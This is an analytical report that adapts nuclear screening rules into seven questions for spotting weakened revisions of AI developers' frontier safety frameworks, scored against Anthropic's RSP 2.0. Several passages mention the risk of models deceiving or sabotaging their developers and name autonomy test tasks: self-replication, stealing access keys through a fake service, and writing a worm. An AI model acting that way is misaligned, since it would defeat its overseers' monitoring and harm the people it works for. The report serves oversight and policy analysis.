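# Screening questions applied to revisions of frontier AI safety frameworks, 2024 to 2026

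## Frontier safety frameworks and their published versions

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do when a model has them. "Frontier" means the most capable models of the day. The frameworks cover large dangers, such as models that help someone build a biological weapon, carry out serious cyberattacks, or are good enough at AI research to speed up the building of their own successors. Rude, biased or false answers mostly fall under other company rules.

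METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, proposed the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In the same month, sixteen companies promised at an international AI summit in Seoul to write their own frameworks. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, they are Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI.

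No law initially required companies to have frontier safety frameworks, and Anthropic (2026) still described the third version of its policy as voluntary. Legislators have since adopted the idea. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research institute, also lists New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as laws that built on the companies' documents. The companies still write and revise the frameworks themselves.

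### The if-then rule

Most frameworks rest on the rule that if a model reaches a certain level of a dangerous capability, the developer must have more safeguards in place before continuing. This level is called a capability threshold. Safeguards are protections that the framework requires, such as security against theft of the model or filters against misuse.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each danger OpenAI tracks. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must have such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each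 step.

In August 2026, OpenAI's tests suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold. On 7 August the company said it was pausing internal work on Astra until that work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. This satisfied the condition, so the "then" half of the commitment applied.

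Such a rule must also specify what the company will do if the safeguards are not ready. Under Anthropic's first policy, which was the plainest on this point, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Of the twelve frameworks METR surveyed, nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development.

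A developer can weaken a rule that ties a safeguard to a threshold by raising the threshold, reducing the safeguard or handing the judgement to different people, and the rule will still read as a promise. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also separated the safeguards it plans to build on its own from those it recommends to the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to alone. The threshold table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists both kinds side by side, so a reader has to check which column a safeguard is in.

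### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

The three developers define their thresholds mostly in words, with few numbers. Each has a threshold for weapons that could kill on a large scale, but the versions in force in 2025 all word it differently.

- Anthropic's threshold concerned a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.
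- OpenAI's High threshold concerned a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021.
- Google DeepMind's threshold concerned a model that gives actors with low to medium resources enough extra ability to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, or CCLs. Its wording is the hardest of the three to test directly because it refers to expected harm. A laboratory can measure whether novices with a chatbot complete a procedure more often than novices without one, but expected harm also depends on how many people would try and how far they would get. All three definitions leave much to judgement, and changing two or three words can shift any of the thresholds. Magic and xAI are exceptions among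 the twelve companies, since METR found that both rely heavily on quantitative test scores.

Developers run evaluations to test what a model can do in the dangerous field and how close it is to a threshold. They want a warning before the model reaches the threshold, because it can gain ability between rounds of tests. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes "early warning evaluations", which Google DeepMind would run often enough to have notice before a model reached a CCL. Whether the warning comes in time depends on how often the developer tests, how large a margin it leaves, and how hard the testers try to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. A badly prompted model will look weaker than it is. METR found commitments on elicitation in only seven of the twelve frameworks.

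The interval between rounds of testing can be measured in months or in effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithmic efficiency. In Anthropic's example, using three times the computation with algorithms that are three times as efficient produces a ninefold increase in effective compute. A developer that counted only raw computation would record a threefold increase. Anthropic's earlier policies tied new rounds of testing to growth in effective compute as well as to elapsed time.

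The safeguards that follow a positive test fall into two main groups. The first protects the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines, remove its refusals, and avoid the filters on the developer's website. METR found commitments on the security of weights in eleven of the twelve frameworks.

Developers often describe the strength of that security using a scale that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published in 2024. Each of its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, corresponds to the attackers a system should be able to stop. A system at SL1 should stop amateurs, one at SL3 criminal gangs and insiders, and one at SL5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. When Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for some future models, it means protection against the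 ordinary operations of leading state hacking groups.

The second group covers misuse by people who reach the model through an app or a paid API. Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, for models that could help novices with biological or chemical weapons, include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for outsiders who find ways round the classifiers. ASL-3 also includes security measures. Newer texts add the risk that the model itself may deceive or sabotage its developer. The protections against this are monitoring the model's actions, limiting its access and testing its behaviour.

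### Who decides

At all three companies, the people who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough either work for the company or sit on one of its governing bodies.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decisions on the company's risk assessments and the resulting development and release plans. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that appoints some of the directors. Under the current text, the board and the Trust must also approve an assessment when it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose the same risk. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the tests and safeguards and recommends a course of action,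 and the company's leadership decides.

Google's arrangements are harder to determine. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an unofficial summary by ConductAtlas, reports that a corporate governance body must approve a safety case (a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) before general release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter review of the newest edition, is positive overall but finds the governance section thin and notes that the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

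The power to change the framework matters as much as the power to apply it. Under Anthropic's rule, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. The company publishes the new text, with a record of the differences, no later than the day it takes effect.

### The versions compared

Anyone can compare the old and new text of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks because successive versions of each are public. The first version of each framework serves as a baseline, and twelve revisions follow. The last column of the table shows what each developer published to help readers find the changes. A redline is a copy of the document that marks every change from the previous version, and a changelog lists changes in the developer's own words.

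| Developer and version | Date | Role | Developer's record of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Baseline | |
| Anthropic 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Revision | Changelog |
| Anthropic 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Revision | Changelog |
| Anthropic 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Revision | Redline and changelog |
| Anthropic 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Revision | Explanatory post |
| Anthropic 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Revision | Redline and changelog |
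| Anthropic 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Revision | Redline and changelog |
| Anthropic 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revision | Redline and changelog |
| Anthropic 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revision | Changelog |
| OpenAI, first framework | December 2023 | Baseline | |
| OpenAI 2 | 15 April 2025 | Revision | Announcement |
| Google DeepMind 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Baseline | |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Revision | Announcement |
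| Google DeepMind 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Revision | Announcement |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Revision | Changelog |

Anthropic's dates are when each version took effect, and the others are publication dates. Only one of the twelve revisions, Anthropic's 3.4, comes from the second half of 2026. Google's 3.1 was still the newest edition on 23 September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). The table of contents of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) still lists separate assessments against Critical Capability Levels and against the lower "tracked" levels that 3.1 introduced.

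In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates back to 2023 (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). It had not published a finished text by October. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, and rated it Critical, up from High for its predecessor (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*). The two 2025 thresholds, High and Critical, were evidently still in use.

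Eight of the twelve revisions are Anthropic's, and five of those appeared within four and a half months in 2026. Anthropic's version 2.2 amends a footnote, while the company describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite. OpenAI's single revision came sixteen months after its baseline. Counting versions would therefore be a poor measure of how much any company loosened or tightened its rules, so the screening questions apply to each change within a revision.

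Anthropic's old versions are the easiest to find. On its page for the policy, Anthropic (2026) links every edition back to 1.0, with redlines for 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, and it keeps a changelog at the end of the policy. It has no redline for 3.0, but one would be of little use because Anthropic wrote that version afresh. Google DeepMind lists its four versions with their dates on its frontier safety page, without redlines. It announced 2.0 and 3.0 in blog posts, but 3.1 only in a note added to the 3.0 announcement. AGORA, a third-party archive of AI policy documents, also has entries for the older Google texts, including *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, which its editors mark as defunct.

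OpenAI's announcement of version 2 groups the changes by topic, calls them "targeted improvements", and contains no marked-up text. A company chooses which changes to include in such an announcement, and may leave out a deletion that it considers unimportant or prefers not to advertise. A changelog has the same weakness to a lesser degree. For eight of the twelve revisions, then, finding every change means reading the old and new documents side by side.

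## The seven screening questions and how answers are scored

The seven screening questions help a reader who is comparing an old AI framework with a new one pick out the changes that deserve an explanation. They are adapted from a United States rule for nuclear power plants, section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59). Plants replace parts and rewrite procedures all the time, and the regulator cannot approve every change, so the rule sets out which changes need its approval.

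### How the nuclear rule works

Every licensed plant has a safety analysis report, which describes its equipment and procedures and contains the analyses of how it would withstand accidents. The operator keeps this report up to date. The current text of the rule is in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. An operator may change equipment or procedures described in the report without first asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as long as the change leaves the technical specifications in the licence alone and meets none of eight criteria. If the change meets even one, the operator must obtain a licence amendment before making it. The criteria cover any change that would:

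1. make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely;
3. make the consequences of an accident in the report more than minimally worse;
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse;
5. create the possibility of an accident of a different type from any in the report;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any in the report;
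7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the fuel cladding or the containment building;
8. depart from the method of analysis that the report used to show that the plant is safe.

Under the criterion on methods, an operator does not need approval to adjust a method if the results are essentially the same or more cautious, or to switch to a different method that the NRC has already approved for that purpose.

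A change can meet a criterion and still be safe. *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, describes the rule as "a threshold for regulatory review" and not a final determination of safety. The operator first does engineering work to satisfy itself that a change is safe, then applies the criteria to find out whether the NRC must also agree.

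Checking a change against eight criteria takes time, so the industry first uses a shorter step called screening. NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021), a manual for inspectors, defines screening as the operator's own process for deciding whether a change needs the full evaluation. A change that does not need the evaluation "screens out", and the operator can go ahead. NEI justified this step by arguing that a change with no link to a safety function could never meet the criteria, so evaluating it would waste effort.

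The NEI guidelines, NEI 96-07, explain how to screen a change. The NRC first endorsed them in November 2000, and its *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, "Changes, Tests, and Experiments"* (2021), also called Regulatory Guide 1.187, still accepts them as a way to comply, with some clarifications. In the final draft, which NEI sent to the NRC in February 2000, an operator considers whether the change would harm a function that the safety analysis report relies on. The draft's sample questions include whether the change makes equipment less reliable, reduces backup systems, turns an automatic feature into a manual one, or slows the staff's response.

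If an operator concludes after a full evaluation that a change needs no amendment, it must write down its reasons. It must also send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every 24 months, and keep the records of changes to the plant itself until the licence ends. Inspectors can then check the operator's answers.

### The questions and their nuclear counterparts

The nuclear industry has used this kind of screening for documents as well as equipment. An NEI bulletin contains a screening process, "similar to 10 CFR 50.59", for technical reports on the ageing of plant materials. The process helps the industry decide whether utilities can use a new or revised report without prior NRC approval.

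The seven questions apply the idea of screening to the text of AI frameworks. They have no official standing and match the nuclear criteria only loosely. Four of the seven have a counterpart among the eight nuclear criteria.

| Name | Question | Nearest nuclear criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard question | Does the new text drop, lower or narrow a protection that the old text required? | Likelihood and consequences of malfunctions in safety equipment |
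| Threshold question | Does a capability threshold become higher, less definite or absent? | Design limits for barriers |
| Detection question | Do tests become rarer, cover fewer models or leave a smaller margin before a threshold? | Methods of analysis |
| Coverage question | Does a type of harm that the old text tracked lose its place? | Accidents of a different type |
| Authority question | Does the power to decide, approve, veto or be informed move to someone else? | None |
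| Bindingness question | Does a requirement become a goal, recommendation or intention, or gain an exception? | None |
| Timing question | Had the developer already broken the requirement being changed, or was it about to have to meet it? | None |

The safeguard question includes narrowing because a developer can weaken a protection without lowering its quality, for instance by keeping a filter but applying it to fewer products. Unlike the nuclear criteria, the question makes no exception for minimal reductions. Nuclear engineers can judge what is minimal because industry standards sort accidents by how often to expect them, from about once a year at a plant to never in its lifetime. AI developers have no comparable record of accidents. Any reduction, however small, therefore gets a "yes", and the developer can explain in its justification why the effect is negligible.

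Raising a threshold lets a more capable model go without extra safeguards. Making a threshold vaguer can have the same effect, because the developer has more freedom to judge that a model has not reached it. For example, a developer might replace "completes the task in half of attempts" with "performs the task reliably". The nuclear criterion on barrier limits covers any change, in either direction. The threshold question covers only changes that make a threshold easier to stay under, so a lowered threshold counts as an improvement.

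The closest match to the detection question is a screening example in the NEI draft. An operator wants to move its staff from eight-hour to twelve-hour shifts, so they would make their mid-shift inspection rounds every six hours instead of every four. The plant's safety analysis assumes that a round would discover a break in a high-energy pipe within four hours. The new schedule violates that assumption, so the change needs a full evaluation even though it alters no equipment. Testing an AI model less often similarly lets a danger go unnoticed for longer, and a smaller margin delays the warning.

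The coverage question concerns framework revisions that remove the analysis of a hazard that still exists, whereas its nuclear counterpart concerns plant changes that create a hazard the safety analysis never considered. Either change leaves a real hazard unanalysed. The NRC does not count a possible break in a smaller pipe as a different type of accident if the safety analysis already covers a break in a larger pipe in the same area, because the larger break is the worse case. The same reasoning applies to merged categories in a framework. The answer is "no" if a developer moves a type of harm into a broader category with a threshold that still covers it, and "yes" if the harm moves to a list of topics for future research.

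The authority question departs from nuclear practice. In one example in the NEI draft, a plant's safety report names the shift supervisor as the person who authorises releases of radioactive liquid. The operator can give this job to someone else without a full evaluation, because the safety analyses do not depend on who holds it. Changes to staffing and to safety review committees fall under separate quality-assurance rules. But a nuclear plant has an outside regulator regardless of who authorises a release. The AI companies judge their own models, so changing who makes the judgement can change the outcome even if every threshold stays the same. The question applies to any transfer of authority, including one to a more independent body, so it will flag some changes that most people would welcome.

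The bindingness question has no counterpart among the eight criteria because a nuclear operator cannot turn a legal requirement into a goal by editing its own documents. It has to apply for an exemption. The NEI draft does contain a physical analogy, in which a safety report states that a locked valve keeps a certain pipe closed, and the operator proposes to replace the lock with a procedure telling staff to keep the valve shut. The valve has the same purpose as before, but it now depends on people following an instruction, so the change needs a full evaluation. Changing "will" to "aims to" in a framework also keeps the purpose but no longer binds the developer to it. Adding an exception has the same effect, but only in the cases it covers.

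Only the timing question needs facts from outside the two texts. A developer that has missed a deadline, or is about to, can comply by doing the work or by changing the rule, and changing the rule is usually easier. Nuclear guidance treats a plant that already departs from its approved design as a matter for corrective action, with separate instructions for temporary fixes. A "yes" to the timing question does not prove a bad motive, since the developer may have learned that the rule was unworkable only when it tried to follow it. But readers need to know about the deadline to judge the developer's explanation.

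### Scoring rules

Each question applies to a single change, not to a whole document. A change can be an addition, a rewording or a removal, as in the nuclear rule. The NEI draft requires operators to evaluate unrelated changes separately, even if made at the same time, but allows them to evaluate changes together if one depends on the other. The same principle works for text, so deleting a definition along with the only rule that used it counts as one change, while shortening a deadline in one paragraph and replacing a committee in another counts as two.

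Each question is answered "yes", "no", or "cannot tell from the public text", and only "yes" produces a flag. A nuclear operator rarely needs the third answer because it can inspect its own plant and files, but an outside reader of a framework has only what the company publishes. For example, if a developer replaces a published list of security measures with a reference to an internal standard, the new standard may be stricter or weaker than the old list, so the answer to the safeguard question is "cannot tell". Someone using the questions before a revision took effect could ask the developer. For past revisions the gap in the record remains, and counting it as a flag would treat missing information as evidence of a weakening.

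A change that gets a "yes" on several questions counts as one flagged change, but the record lists each of those questions. This shows which questions flag changes that the others miss. If two questions always flag the same changes, one of them is probably unnecessary.

Improvements go in a separate record and do not cancel flags. The NEI draft applies the same rule to the eight criteria, so an operator cannot make up for a more frequent accident by reducing its consequences. Without this rule, a developer could avoid explaining a weaker safeguard by adding an unrelated new test to the same revision. Readers may still conclude that a revision is an improvement overall, but they have to weigh the gains and losses themselves.

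The developer's label for a change, such as "minor" or "clarifying", does not affect the score. Nuclear operators do not have to evaluate editorial corrections and clarifications, but only if these leave the substance unchanged. A truly editorial change to a framework needs no exemption because it gets seven "no" answers. The answers depend on a change's effect, not its subject. NEI's *Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (2020) warns operators against treating the introduction of software as harmful in itself, and tells them to look at its effect on the functions in the safety report. Likewise, a change to a biological-weapons threshold gets a flag only if it raises the threshold, makes it less definite or removes it.

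Scoring uses only what was publicly known on the day the revision came out, and later events appear separately. The aim is to find out what the questions would have revealed at the time. For example, someone who knows that OpenAI's Astra model reached the Critical threshold in 2026 will read the cybersecurity clauses of the company's 2025 framework with more suspicion than an analyst could have done in April 2025.

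These rules reduce disagreement between scorers but cannot remove it. Nuclear engineers have answered differently even with shared guidance. NEI acknowledged in a 2020 document that operators had not applied earlier guidance on digital equipment consistently or thoroughly, and the NRC reports that its inspectors found inconsistent evaluations at some plants. Phrases such as "less definite" and "narrow" leave at least as much room for judgement. Showing the old and new wording with each answer lets readers check it.

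### The reference list

To learn whether the questions work, one needs something to check their answers against. The reference list serves this purpose. It contains the changes in each revision that outside analysts, or the developer itself, identified as a weakening. Comparing the answers with the list gives three results:

- A question has caught a weakening if the change is on the list and the question flags it.
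- It has missed a weakening if the change is on the list and the question does not flag it. An answer of "cannot tell" counts as a miss.
- It has raised a false alarm if it flags a change that analysts judged neutral or an improvement.

If one question misses a weakening, the miss is often harmless because another question may flag it. For example, the safeguard question is meant to flag a cut in security, so the coverage question should not. The set misses a weakening only if none of the seven questions flags it.

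False alarms also do harm, as the history of the nuclear rule shows. According to the NEI draft, before the NRC revised the rule in 1999, operators prepared amendment requests for many changes with little or no effect on their plants, and dropped some beneficial changes to avoid the process. The revision added the allowance for minimal increases partly to stop this. A flagged change to an AI framework would need only a justification and a review, which is less work than a licence amendment. Still, a developer that had to justify dozens of harmless edits might start to write all its justifications carelessly, or put off useful revisions.

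The reference list is a weak standard of truth. Critics notice what they look for, so an analyst who worries about the theft of model weights will study the security clauses and may skip the section on governance. Major revisions also attract more readers than small ones. GovAI wrote a long analysis of Anthropic's version 3.0, but few people have reason to write about an amended footnote. A short list may therefore mean that a revision weakened little, or that few people examined it. If critics miss a weakening and the questions don't detect it, it will not appear in the results.

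Some flagged changes will have no published verdict. They are recorded as unjudged flags and count as neither caught nor false alarms. Counting them as false alarms would lower the questions' score for finding something that critics overlooked, and counting them as successes would assume that the flags are correct, which is what needs testing.

Developers also dispute some entries. A company may accept that it removed a requirement but deny that this weakened the framework, perhaps because the requirement was unclear or another clause now covers it. A disputed change stays on the list, with the developer's objection beside it. Removing the entry would give the company a veto over the standard, and omitting the objection would present a contested judgement as fact. An entry is more reliable when the developer itself acknowledges the weakening, since companies have little reason to exaggerate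 how much they have weakened their own frameworks.

Another problem is that the published criticism is older than the questions. Anyone who writes questions today can hardly avoid being influenced by familiar complaints about past revisions, so their questions will match the listed criticism more easily than criticism of a future revision. A high number of catches would show that the questions can reproduce what informed critics noticed, but it would be weaker evidence of how well they work on a text that nobody has criticised yet.

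### An invented clause, scored

Suppose a developer's framework says, "The company will repeat its biological-weapons tests on every released model at least every six months." The next version adds an exception, "unless the head of research judges that the model has not materially changed," which the changelog calls a minor clarification. The same revision introduces monthly tests for cyberattack ability. The framework also states that the board must approve any amendment.

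The answer to the safeguard question is "no" because the clause concerns testing, and the company's filters and weight security do not change. The answer to the threshold question is also "no" because the definition of a dangerous model is the same in both versions.

The detection question gets a "yes" because some released models may now go more than six months without a test. Even an unchanged model can become more useful to an attacker over time, as people find better ways to prompt it and better tools to connect it to. The developer must respond to the flag, and it might have a good reply, such as a plan to repeat the tests whenever a better prompting method appears.

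Biological weapons are still one of the harms that the company tracks, so the coverage question gets a "no".

The answer to the authority question is "yes", because the power to excuse a model from a test has moved from the board to an executive. The old sentence gave nobody the power to skip a test, so the company could excuse a model only by amending the framework, which required the board's approval. The head of research can now excuse a model alone.

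The answer to the bindingness question is "yes" because the requirement has gained an exception, even though the sentence still contains the word "will".

The answer to the timing question depends on whether the company had kept to its six-month schedule. If its latest published test results were nine months old and it had given no sign of later tests, a reader could reasonably answer "yes". If it had published results every spring and autumn and the next round was not yet due, the answer would be "no". In this example the company has published no test dates, so the answer is "cannot tell".

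The record therefore shows one flagged change, with a "yes" to the detection, authority and bindingness questions. The label "minor clarification" does not change this result. The new cyberattack tests go into the record of improvements but do not remove the flag. If the company admits a year later that it skipped two rounds of biological tests before the revision, the admission goes into the separate account of later events. The answer to the timing question remains "cannot tell", because nobody outside the company could have known about the skipped tests on the publication date.

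How the flag is scored depends on what analysts wrote about the exception. If an analyst criticised it as a weakening, the detection, authority and bindingness questions caught it and the other four missed it. If analysts welcomed it as a sensible way to save testing time for newer models, the same three questions raised a false alarm. If nobody wrote about it, the flag is unjudged.

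## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.0, October 2024

Anthropic replaced the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 15 October 2024, thirteen months after publishing it. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) presented the new version as "a more flexible and nuanced approach" to risk. On the same day, the company listed four ways it had fallen short of the old version, so version 2.0 is a good test of the timing question.

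### The testing interval and the safety buffer

Version 1.0 required Anthropic to test its models for signs of the next safety level every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run. The three-month rule accounted for improvements that don't need a larger training run, such as those from fine-tuning (a shorter round of extra training) or better tools.

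Anthropic aimed to make its tests trigger while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of the dangerous level. It called this gap the safety buffer and deliberately made it larger than the fourfold testing interval. If a model narrowly avoided triggering a test, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next one and still be short of the dangerous level by a factor of 1.5.

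In version 2.0, Anthropic kept the fourfold rule, extended the three-month testing interval to six months and dropped the sixfold buffer. Staff make informal forecasts of how much a model's test performance will improve by the next round. If a model is just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer may, but need not, limit further training to less than a fourfold increase. Anthropic said the three-month schedule had pushed teams to test more often but less thoroughly. It still called the buffer "an aspirational goal", but considered the science of testing too immature to support a precise figure.

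Both changes get a "yes" on the detection question, because full tests become rarer and the margin no longer has a stated size. The loss of the buffer also gets a "yes" on the bindingness question. That answer is debatable because Anthropic had only "aimed" at a sixfold buffer, but the company counted the missing buffer as a failure to meet the policy's requirements.

### What can happen between two tests

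If a capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. The table applies this formula to a slow and a fast doubling time. The last column adds a month to the new interval, because Anthropic aims to finish testing and decide "within about a month" of the trigger.

| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
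| 7 months | 1.35-fold | 1.8-fold | 2-fold |
| 4 months | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold | 3.4-fold |

Suppose the capability is the length of the tasks a model can complete, and a model can complete two-hour tasks when tested. If that length doubles every four months, it would reach about 3.4 hours after three months and 5.7 hours after six.

The compute trigger shortens the wait for a test when the gain comes from a bigger or more efficient training run. A new model with ten times the effective compute of the last one tested needs a full test whatever the date. At the usual pace of growth, though, the trigger has little effect. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024 the computation used to train frontier models grew 4.2-fold a year and that better algorithms added a further 2.8-fold. Together these make about 11.8-fold a year, so a fourfold increase takes 6.7 months. The six-month limit arrives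 first, and the figures in the table still hold. If effective compute grew a thousandfold a year, the fourfold trigger would be met every 2.4 months and be stricter than the old calendar rule.

Version 2.0's definition of effective compute excludes better prompting, tools and fine-tuning, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had no metric for them. A model that improves only in these ways can go the full six months without a new test. Anthropic informally estimated that these improvements add another threefold a year, which brings total growth to about 35-fold a year. At that rate, a model improves by the equivalent of 2.4-fold in three months and 5.9-fold in six. A sixfold buffer would just about have covered six months, but Anthropic removed the buffer in the same revision.

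### The autonomy threshold

In version 1.0, a model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. An appendix listed five tasks that would each take a skilled person two to eight hours, such as building a fake copy of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys, or writing a worm that spreads to badly protected computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, with a budget of roughly $1,000 per try. It met the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks (three of the five).

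Version 2.0 turned the ability to do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks autonomously into a checkpoint. When a model reaches it, Anthropic must run further tests and "aims" to have met the ASL-3 security standard or be close to it. Version 2.0 also set a much higher threshold for requiring safeguards. A model reaches that threshold by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or by causing a dramatic acceleration in AI development. Anthropic defined the acceleration as two years of average progress in one year, or roughly a thousandfold growth in effective compute. It split this threshold in two in version 2.1 and clarified it in version 3.1.

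Anthropic explained that it no longer believed the earlier abilities called for ASL-3. In *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one critic found this inadequate, arguing that the ability to self-replicate was already concerning and that the company had replaced it with something much riskier without saying why. The change of view is smaller than it looks, because in version 1.0 Anthropic already thought that a model at this level would be unlikely to survive in the outside world by itself, and that the main danger was somebody stealing the model and misusing it.

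The answer to the threshold question is "yes" because the threshold is higher, and the answer to the bindingness question is "yes" because "must" became "aims". The coverage question also gets a "yes" because self-replication no longer has a threshold that requires safeguards. Anthropic put off deciding whether it needs one until a model reaches the checkpoint. The new threshold for AI research is recorded as an improvement, since version 1.0 mentioned this danger only in its speculation about ASL-4.

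The safeguard question gets a "no", because the effect of a higher threshold on safeguards counts only under the threshold question.

### From numbers to descriptions

Version 2.0 replaces a list of test tasks and pass marks with a Capability Report, in which staff must make the case that a model is far enough below each threshold. If they cannot, Anthropic must act as though the model had crossed the threshold. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which is an improvement. Anthropic made the change because fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

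SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' risk management, criticised the revision for replacing precise definitions with vague ones. It contrasted the old 50% pass mark with the new threshold for AI research, and warned that Anthropic could move its thresholds as its models improved. It also found the safeguards vague, with objectives in place of concrete measures. SaferAI had expected the policy to become more specific as the company gained experience.

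SaferAI's main example is less clear-cut than it seems, because the new threshold also contains a number. But the thousandfold figure is harder to check than a pass mark, because it depends on measuring or projecting a year of progress across the whole industry. Another reader who compared the two versions agreed that the new one was vaguer and its autonomy threshold much higher, but doubted that version 1.0 had been precise. The 50% mark was version 1.0's only exact threshold, and Anthropic described the tasks behind it as examples and placeholders.

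The LessWrong critic made a related complaint, that the conditions in the company's promises now depended on the personal judgement of two people: Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, the co-founder who became Responsible Scaling Officer with this version. A defender of the policy replied that the old version had not fully specified any tests either, and that Amodei could only approve or reject a report in which staff had already argued that a model was below the threshold. The critic withdrew part of the complaint but still thought the old conditions more objective, because they depended on a test result. That narrower claim holds up, since even a placeholder test with a pass mark lets an outsider ask whether the model passed.

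The rule on how hard testers must try also became less specific. Under version 1.0, a model counted as ASL-3 if it could reach a dangerous ability with extra work that cost less than 1% as much as its training. Version 2.0 requires testers to match the resources of realistic attackers. This may require more or less effort than the old standard, depending on the attacker, so the answer to the detection question is "cannot tell". The answer to the threshold question is "yes" because the definition no longer includes a figure.

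For ASL-3 safeguards, version 1.0 required records of user prompts and model responses to be kept for at least 30 days. It also expected experts to spend "many dozens of hours" trying to misuse a model in each subject area. Version 2.0 calls for "any necessary retention of logs" and gives no number of hours for expert testing. In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to a list of security measures, such as an inventory of all its software. In version 2.0, it said that it "expected" to use a combination of them. Anthropic published detailed plans for ASL-3 on a separate web page but labelled them non-binding. These changes get a "yes" on the safeguard and bindingness questions.

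### Changes that drew less attention

In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, the next safety level, before training any model beyond the point where it triggered the ASL-3 tests. Without that definition, nobody could test a model for ASL-4 during training. In version 2.0, Anthropic promised to add the ASL-4 thresholds and test an ASL-3 model against them before deploying it. The deadline moved from training to deployment, so the first ASL-4 tests can come later and the answer to the detection question is "yes".

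Version 1.0 treated cyberattacks as a form of catastrophic misuse that could require ASL-3, although Anthropic had not yet developed tests for them. Version 2.0 instead lists them for "ongoing assessment", with no threshold or required safeguards. The answer to both the coverage and threshold questions is "yes".

The threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons now covers models that help people with basic technical training. A model that helped only more skilled groups might have met the old threshold but would not meet the new one, so the threshold question flags the change. The reader who had checked SaferAI's claims mentioned this possibility but did not think the threshold was really weaker, so the flag is a false alarm.

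Anthropic also removed a commitment to defend ASL-2 models against distillation, in which a rival copies a model by training another on its answers. It argued that these models were not yet dangerous enough for copying to matter. The removal is flagged under the safeguard question.

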